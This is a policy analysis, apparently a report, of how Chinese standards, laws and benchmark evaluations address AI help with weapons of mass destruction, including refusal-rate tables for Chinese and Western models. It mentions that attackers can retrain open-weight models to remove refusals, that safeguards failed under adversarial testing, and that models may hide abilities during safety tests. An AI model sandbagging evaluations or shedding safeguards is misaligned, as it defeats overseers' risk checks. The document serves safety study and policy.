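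Refusals also depend on what a single request reveals, so someone who splits a project into innocent-looking questions, or spreads them across several companies' models, may never trigger one. To address this, companies can give sensitive answers only to customers whose identity and workplace they have checked. TC260's reference to users' actual scenarios would allow this restriction but doesn't specify it.

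End-use tracing is the only one of these technical measures explicitly meant to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction. TC260 asks for a better "ability to trace the end use of AI systems" to prevent uses such as making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The idea comes from export control, where the seller of a sensitive machine asks who will operate it and for what, and an inspector can later visit the factory. An AI provider could do something similar by checking identities, keeping records of conversations, looking for suspicious patterns across them, and asking business customers what they are building.

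Companies in China already have part of what they would need to trace use, since Chinese rules require many online services to verify users' real identities. But a conversation shows only what someone asked, not what they did next. Unlike a machine tool, which stays in one place after the sale, advice leaves no trace in the laboratory where somebody follows it. A business customer who resells access may also not know who the final user is. TC260 doesn't say how long to keep records, what pattern should raise an alarm or whom to tell. The phrase "improve the ability" also sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by tracing slightly better than it did last year.

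The 2024 edition's items on data also say that companies supplying AI models and algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements. This clause adds nothing to existing legal restrictions. It and the clause on end use are odd inclusions because the passages on risk never mention foreign weapons programmes. The terrorism framing would explain data exclusion and refusals, but checks on end use and exports belong to the proliferation framing. TC260 does not explain why it included both kinds of measure.

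### Testing before release

Framework 1.0 calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for the registration of systems that are used in specific industries or whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold". TC260 doesn't give a number for the threshold or a unit for measuring reasoning capacity. It also doesn't say what a test should look for, so a company could test for insults and false medical claims without including any questions about weapons.

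Framework 2.0 added a way to grade risk, which Sheehan and Singer describe as based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Framework 3.0 keeps these three dimensions in its principles. They suit WMD less well than ordinary harms. A faulty system is worse with 100 million users than with a thousand, but one person using a capable model to build a weapon could do enormous damage even if the model had only a few hundred users. Unless the detailed grading rules correct for this, a specialised biology model used in a few laboratories could get a low grade for scale.

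央广网 quotes Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, as saying that under Framework 3.0 companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should recheck them and carry out spot checks. The content of the tests should change with the technology. This arrangement is sensible on paper, and would make companies somewhat less tempted to grade themselves generously. Li doesn't say which third parties would have the expertise or clearance to judge answers about pathogens.

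The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The new version added a category for frontier risks, which includes "misuse in dangerous domains". CAICT announced tests for the first half of 2026 that covered only part of the benchmark, and its first published results concerned AI agents on phones and other devices. Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

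In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary safety commitments. These include having dedicated safety teams and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. CAICT asked the firms to report by the following March on how they were carrying out the commitments, including what data they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI compares these commitments with those that companies, three of them Chinese, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which put more emphasis on defining thresholds for unacceptable risk. Neither set is enforceable, but thresholds matter because a company without one can run every test it promised and release the model whatever the results.

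A newer problem is that models may hide their abilities during a test, which TC260's Framework 3.0 says challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge might mean that the model can't help, or that it hid its ability to. Testers can partly get round this by fine-tuning a copy of the model to answer as well as it can, though that takes more work than asking it questions.

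### How open weights undo the later safeguards

Safeguards that depend on a company running the model stop working once somebody else runs it. A user with a downloaded copy can switch off the classifiers around it, retrain it to stop refusing, and work without an account or logs. TC260 concedes much of this in Framework 3.0. Of TC260's measures from 2024, only data exclusion still affects the model after release. Testing is still useful, but the developer can act on the results only before release, because it can't withdraw the model if a danger comes to light later.

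A determined attacker would use a version of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, so testing the original version mainly measures a safeguard that the attacker won't face. A useful test would therefore also include a version from which the testers had removed the refusals.

The countermeasure in Framework 2.0 is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another. This addresses cases where a developer unknowingly inherits flaws from the model they build on, but it does not stop someone from deliberately removing safeguards to get help with weapons.

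Several authors would make openness depend on risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety, rather than treating openness as a goal in itself. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, propose a similar scheme for China, which Concordia AI summarises. They see no urgent need to regulate open models now but expect this to change if capabilities rise sharply. They find that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread, and they want a permanent national centre to do both. Their top tier contains highly capable models that would pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious actors. The middle tier contains models with dual-use potential whose distribution somebody can control, which fits a model behind an access check much better than one that anyone can download.

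Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the Chinese government may introduce 分级管理 ("tiered governance") for open-weight models. So far it has let leading developers release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, all strong Chinese models, as an unacceptable risk. The article also lists benefits of openness for China, including goodwill abroad and foreign companies' use of Chinese technology. The October 2026 export controls on AI don't seem to have changed the policy, since a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls them "not the end of open weight".

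TC260 has given data exclusion only one sentence. Data exclusion is more important in China than in a country whose best models stay on company servers, because it is the one measure that could still work on the models Chinese developers release.

### The rules behind the advice

The main binding rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other departments issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory that only publishes model weights may therefore fall outside them.

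The Interim Measures don't mention weapons of mass destruction. They forbid content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or extremism, or breaks other laws. A neutral technical answer about a pathogen doesn't promote terrorism or extremism, so to forbid it a regulator would have to treat it as a danger to national security or find another law that bans it. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, but most of the biology that worries safety researchers is lawful to read.

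The Interim Measures require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law through its service to warn the user or restrict their access, keep the records and inform the authorities. This would cover a user who was plainly trying to make a weapon, but not a company whose own tests showed that its new model could help with one, because no user has yet done anything. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Because this requirement depends on influence over the public, it can apply even to a chatbot that has no ability in chemistry.

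TC260 added detail in February 2024 with a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which companies use to prepare their assessments. Under one sentence in its general provisions, providers should pay attention to long-term risks, including the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but the sentence sets no requirement that an inspector could check. It also leaves out nuclear weapons and missiles, which Framework 1.0 included seven months later.

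Elsewhere in the document, TC260 sets exact numbers. Providers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. They should also keep at least 500 that it ought to answer, and it should refuse no more than 5% of those. Before collecting data from a source, they should sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. TC260 designed these numbers mainly for political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content. They would be poor limits for weapons knowledge, because a source that is 96% harmless could still contain the few dangerous documents. The question-bank format would work for weapons knowledge, but nobody has filled it with questions about pathogens or nerve agents.

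The document then became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, issued in April 2025 and effective that November. Regulators had circulated a draft, the Chinese central government's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in May 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the final standard still contains the sentence on biological and chemical weapons. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening note on changes since the draft highlights new detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, but does not mention weapons. That is weak evidence, since a translator's note may well skip one sentence. CSET also doubts whether China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete so hard and update their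 models so quickly.

If the sentence was removed, companies lost only a reminder, and their duties did not change. The loss would still matter a little, because this is the document closest to the regulator's decision on whether a chatbot may go online.

A second standard of the same date, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, deals with training data. It would be the natural place to define the "sensitive" weapons data that the Framework says should be excluded. It has separate chapters for pre-training and fine-tuning data, so it also covers companies that retrain someone else's model. In the draft, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, safety covers people's physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Communist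 Party. Physical safety could include protection from weapons, but it is unconfirmed whether the final text lists weapons.

| Document | Force | What it says about WMD | Threshold, test or report for WMD uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Nothing | None; providers must report users' illegal activity |
| TC260's basic security requirements, 2024 | Technical document, used for assessments | One sentence on biological and chemical weapons | None; numerical tests cover other content |
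| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Technical document | Data exclusion and tracing of end use | Registration above an unstated threshold of general capacity |
| GB/T 45654 on services, 2025 | Recommended standard | Unconfirmed | None known |
| GB/T 45652 on training data, 2025 | Recommended standard | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Technical document | Unconfirmed | None known |

Later changes to the law have made little difference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The same issue covers a guide that TC260 published in September 2025 on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. Such a guide applies after something has gone wrong. Developers can measure uplift before anything happens, but no known Chinese rule requires them to report it.

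In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for work that anticipates frontier risks. Concordia AI's list of the committee's priorities for the year includes standards on risk grading and safety guardrails, but none specifically on WMD. The guardrails standard could include a refusal test for weapons questions, built like the 2024 test, and the grading standard could set a number for the threshold that Framework 1.0 left blank.

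## What tests of Chinese models show

TC260 asks developers to keep weapons knowledge out of their models and to limit what the models output. Testers can check the first with exams on hazardous biology or chemistry, and the second by sending harmful requests and counting how often the model refuses. Chinese models do about as well as American ones on the exams, but they mostly refuse harmful requests less often.

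The most detailed public results come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute. In mid-2025 it tested 18 models, including eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba, for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its director also chairs TC260's AI safety working group, so the laboratory's methods could become part of official standards.

### What the models know

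The laboratory measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, with the most sensitive material removed before publication. DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.3% of the 1,273 biology questions and 78.9% of the 408 chemistry questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. The best American results were 87.7% in biology and 79.4% in chemistry. Even Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, small enough to run on a good home computer, got 73.5% in biology.

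These scores are hard to reconcile with TC260's request to exclude weapons data from training. A model whose training data had been filtered as thoroughly as in *Deep Ignorance* should score close to chance. The Chinese developers had removed either none of this material or only a narrow part of it, and the same appears true of the American developers. However, Framework 1.0 was less than a year old at the time, and much of WMDP covers ordinary research knowledge that TC260 may not have meant by "sensitive".

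The laboratory also reports that every model outscored human experts, who scored 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Each baseline comes from only two experts working without reference material, which makes the result less impressive.

Two further tests measured how well models find mistakes in laboratory protocols, which is closer to what a novice would need help with. On the multiple-choice test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, just below the experts' 79.0%. On the other test, which asked for a planted error without listing options, it scored 20.9%, compared with 38.4% for the experts and 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The list of options probably made DeepSeek-R1 look considerably better at finding mistakes than it is.

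### How often they refuse

The laboratory tested refusals in biology with a set of 297 blunt requests and with SOSBench, a set of 600 requests that are more realistic and technical. The table shows some of the laboratory's results, in per cent.

| Model | Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Blunt biology requests refused | Realistic biology requests refused | Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | Realistic chemistry requests refused |
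|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 | 77.2 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 | 78.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 67.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 93.3 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 42.1 | 64.6 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no reasoning | 83.0 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 64.7 | 83.2 |

Biology knowledge varies little between models, but refusal rates vary widely. DeepSeek-V3 refused about one in eight of the realistic biology requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet refused about seven in eight. The developer's nationality explains only part of the difference. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, refused 38.7%, fewer than DeepSeek-R1, and the French open-weight model Mistral Small refused 18.0%.

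Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on refusals. Qwen-3-32B refused 79.1% of the blunt biology requests when it answered at once but 35.7% when it reasoned first. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, refused more often than its standard one.

A refusal rate also depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of a set of blunt chemistry requests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused only 29.5% of that set, compared with 93.9% of the realistic chemistry requests. The two sets evidently reflect different standards for what counts as harmful. No single percentage is therefore a model's true refusal rate, though it is reasonable to compare models on the same set.

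TC260 designed its 95% minimum refusal rate mainly for other content. If a regulator had applied it to these biology questions, every Chinese model would have failed both sets, and no Western model would have passed both.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have a risk management framework separate from TC260's. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an unacceptable outcome. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Past the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access, and past the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

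The framework explains how harm could happen much more specifically than TC260's does. For biology, the laboratory considers four kinds of user, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, and six stages, from having the idea to increasing the effect of an attack. The laboratory then asks which users a given ability would help, and at which stage.

To place a model, the laboratory calculates a safety score. In biology this is the average of four numbers: the share of questions that the model gets *wrong* on WMDP and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the share of harmful requests that it *refuses* on each of the two sets. The yellow line is at 55%. That figure combines the experts' error rate on WMDP (39.5%), an assumed expert error rate on toxicity (20%) and a minimum refusal rate of 80% on each set:

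(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) ÷ 4 ≈ 55

A model that scores less than this has crossed the line. By this formula, DeepSeek-R1 scores 40%, DeepSeek-V3 29% and Qwen-3-32B, when reasoning, 21%. Of the 18 models, only Claude 4 Sonnet (57%) and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B (64%) stay above the line. Llama-3.1-8B has less knowledge than most of the others and refuses more often. In chemistry, where the line is at 51.3%, only Llama-3.1-8B stays above it. On troubleshooting protocols, none of the models crossed the line, though o4-mini came within four points of it.

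The laboratory itself concluded more cautiously that it could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. It found no model past a red line, but in biology and chemistry it proposes numerical thresholds only for yellow lines.

Averaging knowledge with refusals is a poor way to score open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. With both refusal rates set to zero, DeepSeek-R1's score drops from 40% to 6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64% to 20%. A model that never refuses cannot pass, because it would score only 50% even if it got every knowledge question wrong. The formula works for models that run on a company's servers, but most of the Chinese models in the test were open-weight.

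Concordia AI has since tried to fix this together with Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) judges a model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it after altering it. Under the framework, a developer should release the weights in full only if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone maliciously retrained the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the weights in stages or only to vetted users, and in the red zone it should withhold the model.

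They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. That seems right, but they don't say how much lower. They also recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

The laboratory's later paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 more recent models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 from Moonshot, GLM-4.7 from Z.ai and MiniMax-M2.1, but updated the assessments of only five of the seven risks, leaving out biology and chemistry. The laboratory returned to biology in July 2026 with *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, which found that the safeguards of 14 leading Chinese and American models often failed under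 adversarial testing.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests as new models come out, and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers.

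The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and tracks a risk index for each subject. Over the previous year, the highest index of any model had risen by 38% in biology and 17% in chemistry. Reasoning models were far more capable than the others but about equally safe. Among the Chinese developers, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then declined for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The risk indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout.

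Only 15% of the models tested refused more than 80% of the realistic biology requests in SOSBench, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and refusal rates had hardly improved in a year. These shares include Western models, so they describe the industry as a whole.

Concordia AI's results agree closely with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, but the two organisations wrote their framework together and use several of the same question sets, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent tests. A flaw in a shared set such as SOSBench would distort both sets of results.

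More recent editions seem to give mixed results. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It is unconfirmed which models did so, what the threshold measures, or whether any of them crossed it in biology or chemistry.

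Both findings could be true if the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. The new version may also calculate risk differently. The largest rise in any index over a year in the first edition was 50%, so readers can't infer a severalfold increase in danger from a severalfold jump without knowing whether and how the scoring changed.

### Tests from abroad

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most relevant to biology. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out that June, and that its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

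CAISI sent GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions from a private collection and measured how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI presents these results in charts without stating percentages. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but false answers could appear as dangerous as one that gave accurate ones.

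The comparison with American models also depends on how each one ran. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no extra filters, while the American models had all the safeguards of their public versions, including separate classifiers where the company uses them. This is the right comparison for somebody choosing between a downloaded GLM-5.2 and an American chatbot, but it may exaggerate the difference for users of Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

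Other government evaluations provide less evidence about help with these weapons. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in capability. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported on cyber, software, science and mathematics. The details of a later evaluation in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also concern cyberattacks.

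Private groups have looked harder at weapons. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle under adversarial testing that included CBRN threats. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a wider comparison of 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand and sorted them into three groups:

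- 249 that a model should refuse to answer for anyone;
- 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers;
- 144 harmless ones, some of them close to the boundary, that it should always answer.

The most cautious model refused almost all of the questions in the first two groups, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio doesn't name that model or give separate results for Chinese models.

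The third group shows whether a model refuses too much. Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. The cautious models mainly went wrong on questions closely related to the dangerous ones. A developer that makes its model refuse more should therefore expect to frustrate some biologists, but the model can still answer most harmless biology questions.

SecureBio also found that scores could change from one day to the next, because companies adjust the safeguards on their own servers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became much more cautious within three months but still answered the harmless questions as before.

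### What a score leaves out

None of these evaluations measured uplift, which would take a trial with real novices. The Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges that its benchmarks are a stand-in for such a trial. It also cites earlier studies in which a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly. Today's models are far better, so those results may not apply to them, but the studies show that a model can score well on an exam and still give very little practical help.

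The tests can also understate the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that inadequate benchmarks and an exaggerated belief in the need for hands-on skill may create a false sense of security. The laboratory made little effort to draw out its models' full abilities and did not test models connected to specialised biological software. A determined group would make that effort and might well have the software.

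A bigger problem with refusal rates for open-weight models is that users can remove the refusal behavior. Tse and colleagues warn that reviewers can easily overestimate how durable a safeguard is, and CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Not everyone has the skill or equipment to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. Most individuals still lack the hardware to run the largest models, though they can rent it or wait for a smaller model to become as capable.

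The refusal rates are most informative about chatbots that a company runs itself. For models whose weights anyone can download, the knowledge scores are a better guide, and the Chinese models' scores are nearly level with those of the American models.

### What developers publish and regulators check

Outsiders have done most of this testing. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk. But the index's reviewers found that companies' disclosures in general still neglected key categories of risk and that external reviews were far from independent.

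Z.ai has since changed how it releases models. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, cite this as an example of staged release. They don't say whether the evaluations covered biology or chemistry, and the choice of security partners suggests cyberattacks were the main worry. Even so, this is the clearest case here of a Chinese developer holding back weights until it had tested them.

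Regulators have given companies little reason to go further. Their binding rules mainly concern information content, as Sheehan and Singer noted, and no known rule makes release depend on a biology test. A company with a small safety team will naturally assign it to the content tests that can stop a launch.

State-backed testing has been uneven as well. Concordia AI found that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, less than CAICT had planned. CAICT also usually hasn't named the models it tested, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer one.

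CAICT's new category for dangerous misuse is one sign of change. Concordia AI also reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University professor and a prominent voice in Chinese AI policy, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of CBRN misuse had risen from "low" to "medium". But no Chinese regulator is known to have published figures on how often named models refuse weapons questions.

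The laboratories still have a serious case for releasing weights. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, let hospitals and companies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give poorer countries a technology they could not build. Defenders can adapt the models too. Tse and colleagues also say that testers should measure the *added* risk of misuse, which is small if a model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere.

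This last argument is sound for one release but gets weaker over a series of them. Tse and colleagues concede that the total danger can grow a great deal even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available. SecureBio similarly argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical protection if a permissive open-weight model is only about four months behind.

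Chinese laboratories can also cite a shortage of computing power as a reason for doing less safety work. US export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips, which they also need for training models and serving paying customers. Retraining a very large model to see what an attacker could get out of it takes substantial computing power. Putting a few thousand questions to a finished model to measure how often it refuses takes very little, as does filtering training data. A shortage of chips could therefore explain why a laboratory skipped the retraining test, but it hardly explains why the laboratory published no refusal rates.

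## Chinese law on dangerous materials and weapons knowledge

Most of China's binding law on these weapons controls things that people can hold, ship or sell. It applies equally to someone who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help and someone who learned how from a library. China has no single AI law, and Li Qiang's chapter in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) lists the Biosecurity Law among the statutes that China uses against AI misuse instead. These statutes carry penalties, which TC260's guidance lacks, but they cover much less of the learning stage, when a model helps most.

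### The ban on biological weapons

The Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, and its seventh chapter covers bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 61 makes it illegal to "develop, manufacture or otherwise acquire, or store, possess, or use biological weapons", in China Daily's English version, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It is also illegal to incite, finance or assist others "in any way" (以任何方式) to obtain them.

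The definition of a biological weapon in Article 85 closely follows the BWC. A microbe or toxin counts as a weapon if prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose does not justify its type and quantity. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a sample of a dangerous virus, but not a stock far larger than its work needs. The Chinese text covers agents from 任何来源或者任何方法 ("any source or any method"), so it includes a pathogen designed with AI. China Daily's English version wrongly puts "or" before this phrase, which would mean that every microbe counts as a weapon.

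The statute defines bioterrorism more narrowly, as deliberately using pathogens or toxins to endanger health and cause social panic "so as to achieve certain political purpose". A blackmailer, or someone who wants to kill strangers for no cause, would not be a bioterrorist under this wording, but both would still break the weapons ban, which requires no motive. The statute therefore covers more people than the WMD passage of Framework 2.0.

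Article 61 has no exception for state bodies, but under Article 87 the Central Military Commission regulates the armed forces' biosecurity activities separately, following the law's principles.

The chapter sets no penalty for breaking the ban. Article 82 makes violators criminally liable if their act is a crime, and Article 83 refers to other laws where this law sets no penalty for a violation. The Criminal Law therefore determines how severely a court could punish someone for developing a biological weapon.

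### Lists, risk classes and fines

Article 62 requires government departments to publish lists of the organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise those items. "Technology" is broad enough to include an AI model, but no department is known to have listed one.

The fourth chapter, also in China Daily, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk by its potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations registered in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record. They must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. The law defines biotechnology work as recognising, transforming, synthesising and using living things. It is unclear whether this covers designing a virus entirely on a computer, so a regulator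 who wanted to apply these risk classes to a biological design tool would have to argue that it does.

The rules on individuals are much clearer. Individuals may not buy or hold listed equipment or listed "special biological factors" (certain organisms, toxins and other active substances), and they may not set up a pathogen laboratory or do any pathogen experiment. Organisations that buy or import listed items must register them so that officials can trace them.

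The fines vary a good deal:

| Breach | Fine in yuan |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology research that the state prohibits (Article 74) | 1 million to 10 million, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million |
| Research that breaks national safety norms (Article 75) | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| An individual holding listed items or doing pathogen experiments (Article 78) | 100,000 to 1 million |
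| A foreign organisation collecting Chinese genetic material without permission (Article 80) | 1 million to 10 million, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million |

For prohibited research, officials can also ban the people responsible from the field for ten years or for life. The minimum fine for a foreign institute that collects Chinese DNA samples is ten times the minimum for a person who grows pathogens at home, though that person may also go to prison. Even so, foreign access to Chinese genes was evidently a major concern for the drafters.

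Jamestown Foundation's *China's new biosecurity law gives limited insight into government priorities* criticises the law's opening chapters for saying little about enforcement and legal obligations. The criticism also applies to the weapons chapter, which relies on lists that departments have to write later. It applies less to the laboratory rules, which name the person responsible and set a fine.

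Control by list has a more basic weakness, because lists of dangerous species assume that an organism's classification shows what it can do. Synthetic biology undermines that assumption, since a new sequence may belong to no listed species and still be as harmful as one that does. *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a review from Tianjin University, traces this criticism to a 2006 report by a US advisory board. AI could make the problem worse. Zhang Ruiqing, a researcher at a think tank under the State Council, warned in January 2024 that biological design tools might produce dangerous substances without relying on any controlled ones, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*.

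New biotechnology rules have mostly dealt with matters other than dangerous materials and weapons knowledge. State Council Order 818, in force since May 2026, regulates clinical research on new biomedical techniques that act on human cells or molecules. Xinhua's summary of its 58 articles is about patient safety, consent and ethics review. A project to alter a pathogen has no medical purpose and would fall outside the order.

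Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) describes the health commission's November 2026 rules, which bar foreign organisations from collecting human genetic resources in China and require approval to send them abroad. The rules strengthen biosecurity in the sense of keeping Chinese genetic data in the country, but have little bearing on who can obtain a pathogen.

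The legislature also amended the Biosecurity Law in April 2024, as NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* records. The change was mainly administrative and moved powers over human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health commission.

### Crimes

The Criminal Law has no separate offence of making a biological or chemical weapon. Prosecutors would rely on Article 125, which punishes anyone who illegally makes, trades, transports or stores 毒害性、放射性、传染病病原体等物质 ("poisonous or radioactive substances, infectious-disease pathogens and the like") and so endangers public security. The sentence is three to ten years in prison, or in serious cases ten years or more, life imprisonment, or death. Articles 114 and 115 punish people who release such substances. The maximum sentence is death if the release kills or seriously injures someone.

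None of these articles requires a terrorist motive, although the legislature added pathogens and radioactive substances to them through an amendment whose stated purpose was to punish terrorist crimes. It passed the amendment in December 2001, three months after the 11 September attacks. Resolution 1540 was likewise a response to terrorism but is not limited to it. Chinese courts have used Article 125 against ordinary criminals, and a 2003 judicial interpretation applied it to people who made or sold a banned rat poison.

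Under Article 120-2, a person who gathers dangerous items for a terrorist act, trains for one or plans one can receive up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. For other crimes, prosecutors can use Article 22, the general rule against preparing tools or creating the conditions for a crime, though courts may reduce or waive the punishment. Both rules could apply before anyone has handled a pathogen, but prosecutors would have to prove what the person meant to do.

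The Criminal Law also punishes people who teach criminal methods (Article 295) and people who knowingly give technical support to crimes committed over the internet (Article 287-2). These are the law's closest provisions to a rule on weapons knowledge. Both offences depend on a person's state of mind, so a company that releases a general-purpose model with no particular criminal in mind would not clearly commit either.

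The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 defines terrorism more broadly than the Biosecurity Law does, because it covers political, ideological "or similar" ("等") aims. Most of its relevant duties apply to businesses. Producers and importers must put electronic tracking marks on dangerous chemicals and on nuclear and radioactive items, and organisations that hold pathogens must keep them out of illegal channels. A company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a chemical manufacturer.

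Article 19 requires internet companies to stop the spread of terrorist or extremist content, keep the records and report it to the police. Fines start at 200,000 yuan, so a company that lets extremist material circulate risks a larger fine than one that fails to secure a dangerous pathogen. As under the generative AI rules, a neutral technical answer doesn't count as extremist content.

### Export control and the list of four weapons

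China's export control law deals with all four weapons that TC260 names. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services, especially those that could help someone design, develop, produce or use 大规模杀伤性武器及其运载工具 ("weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery"). Technical data count as controlled items, so a company can break the law by emailing a file.

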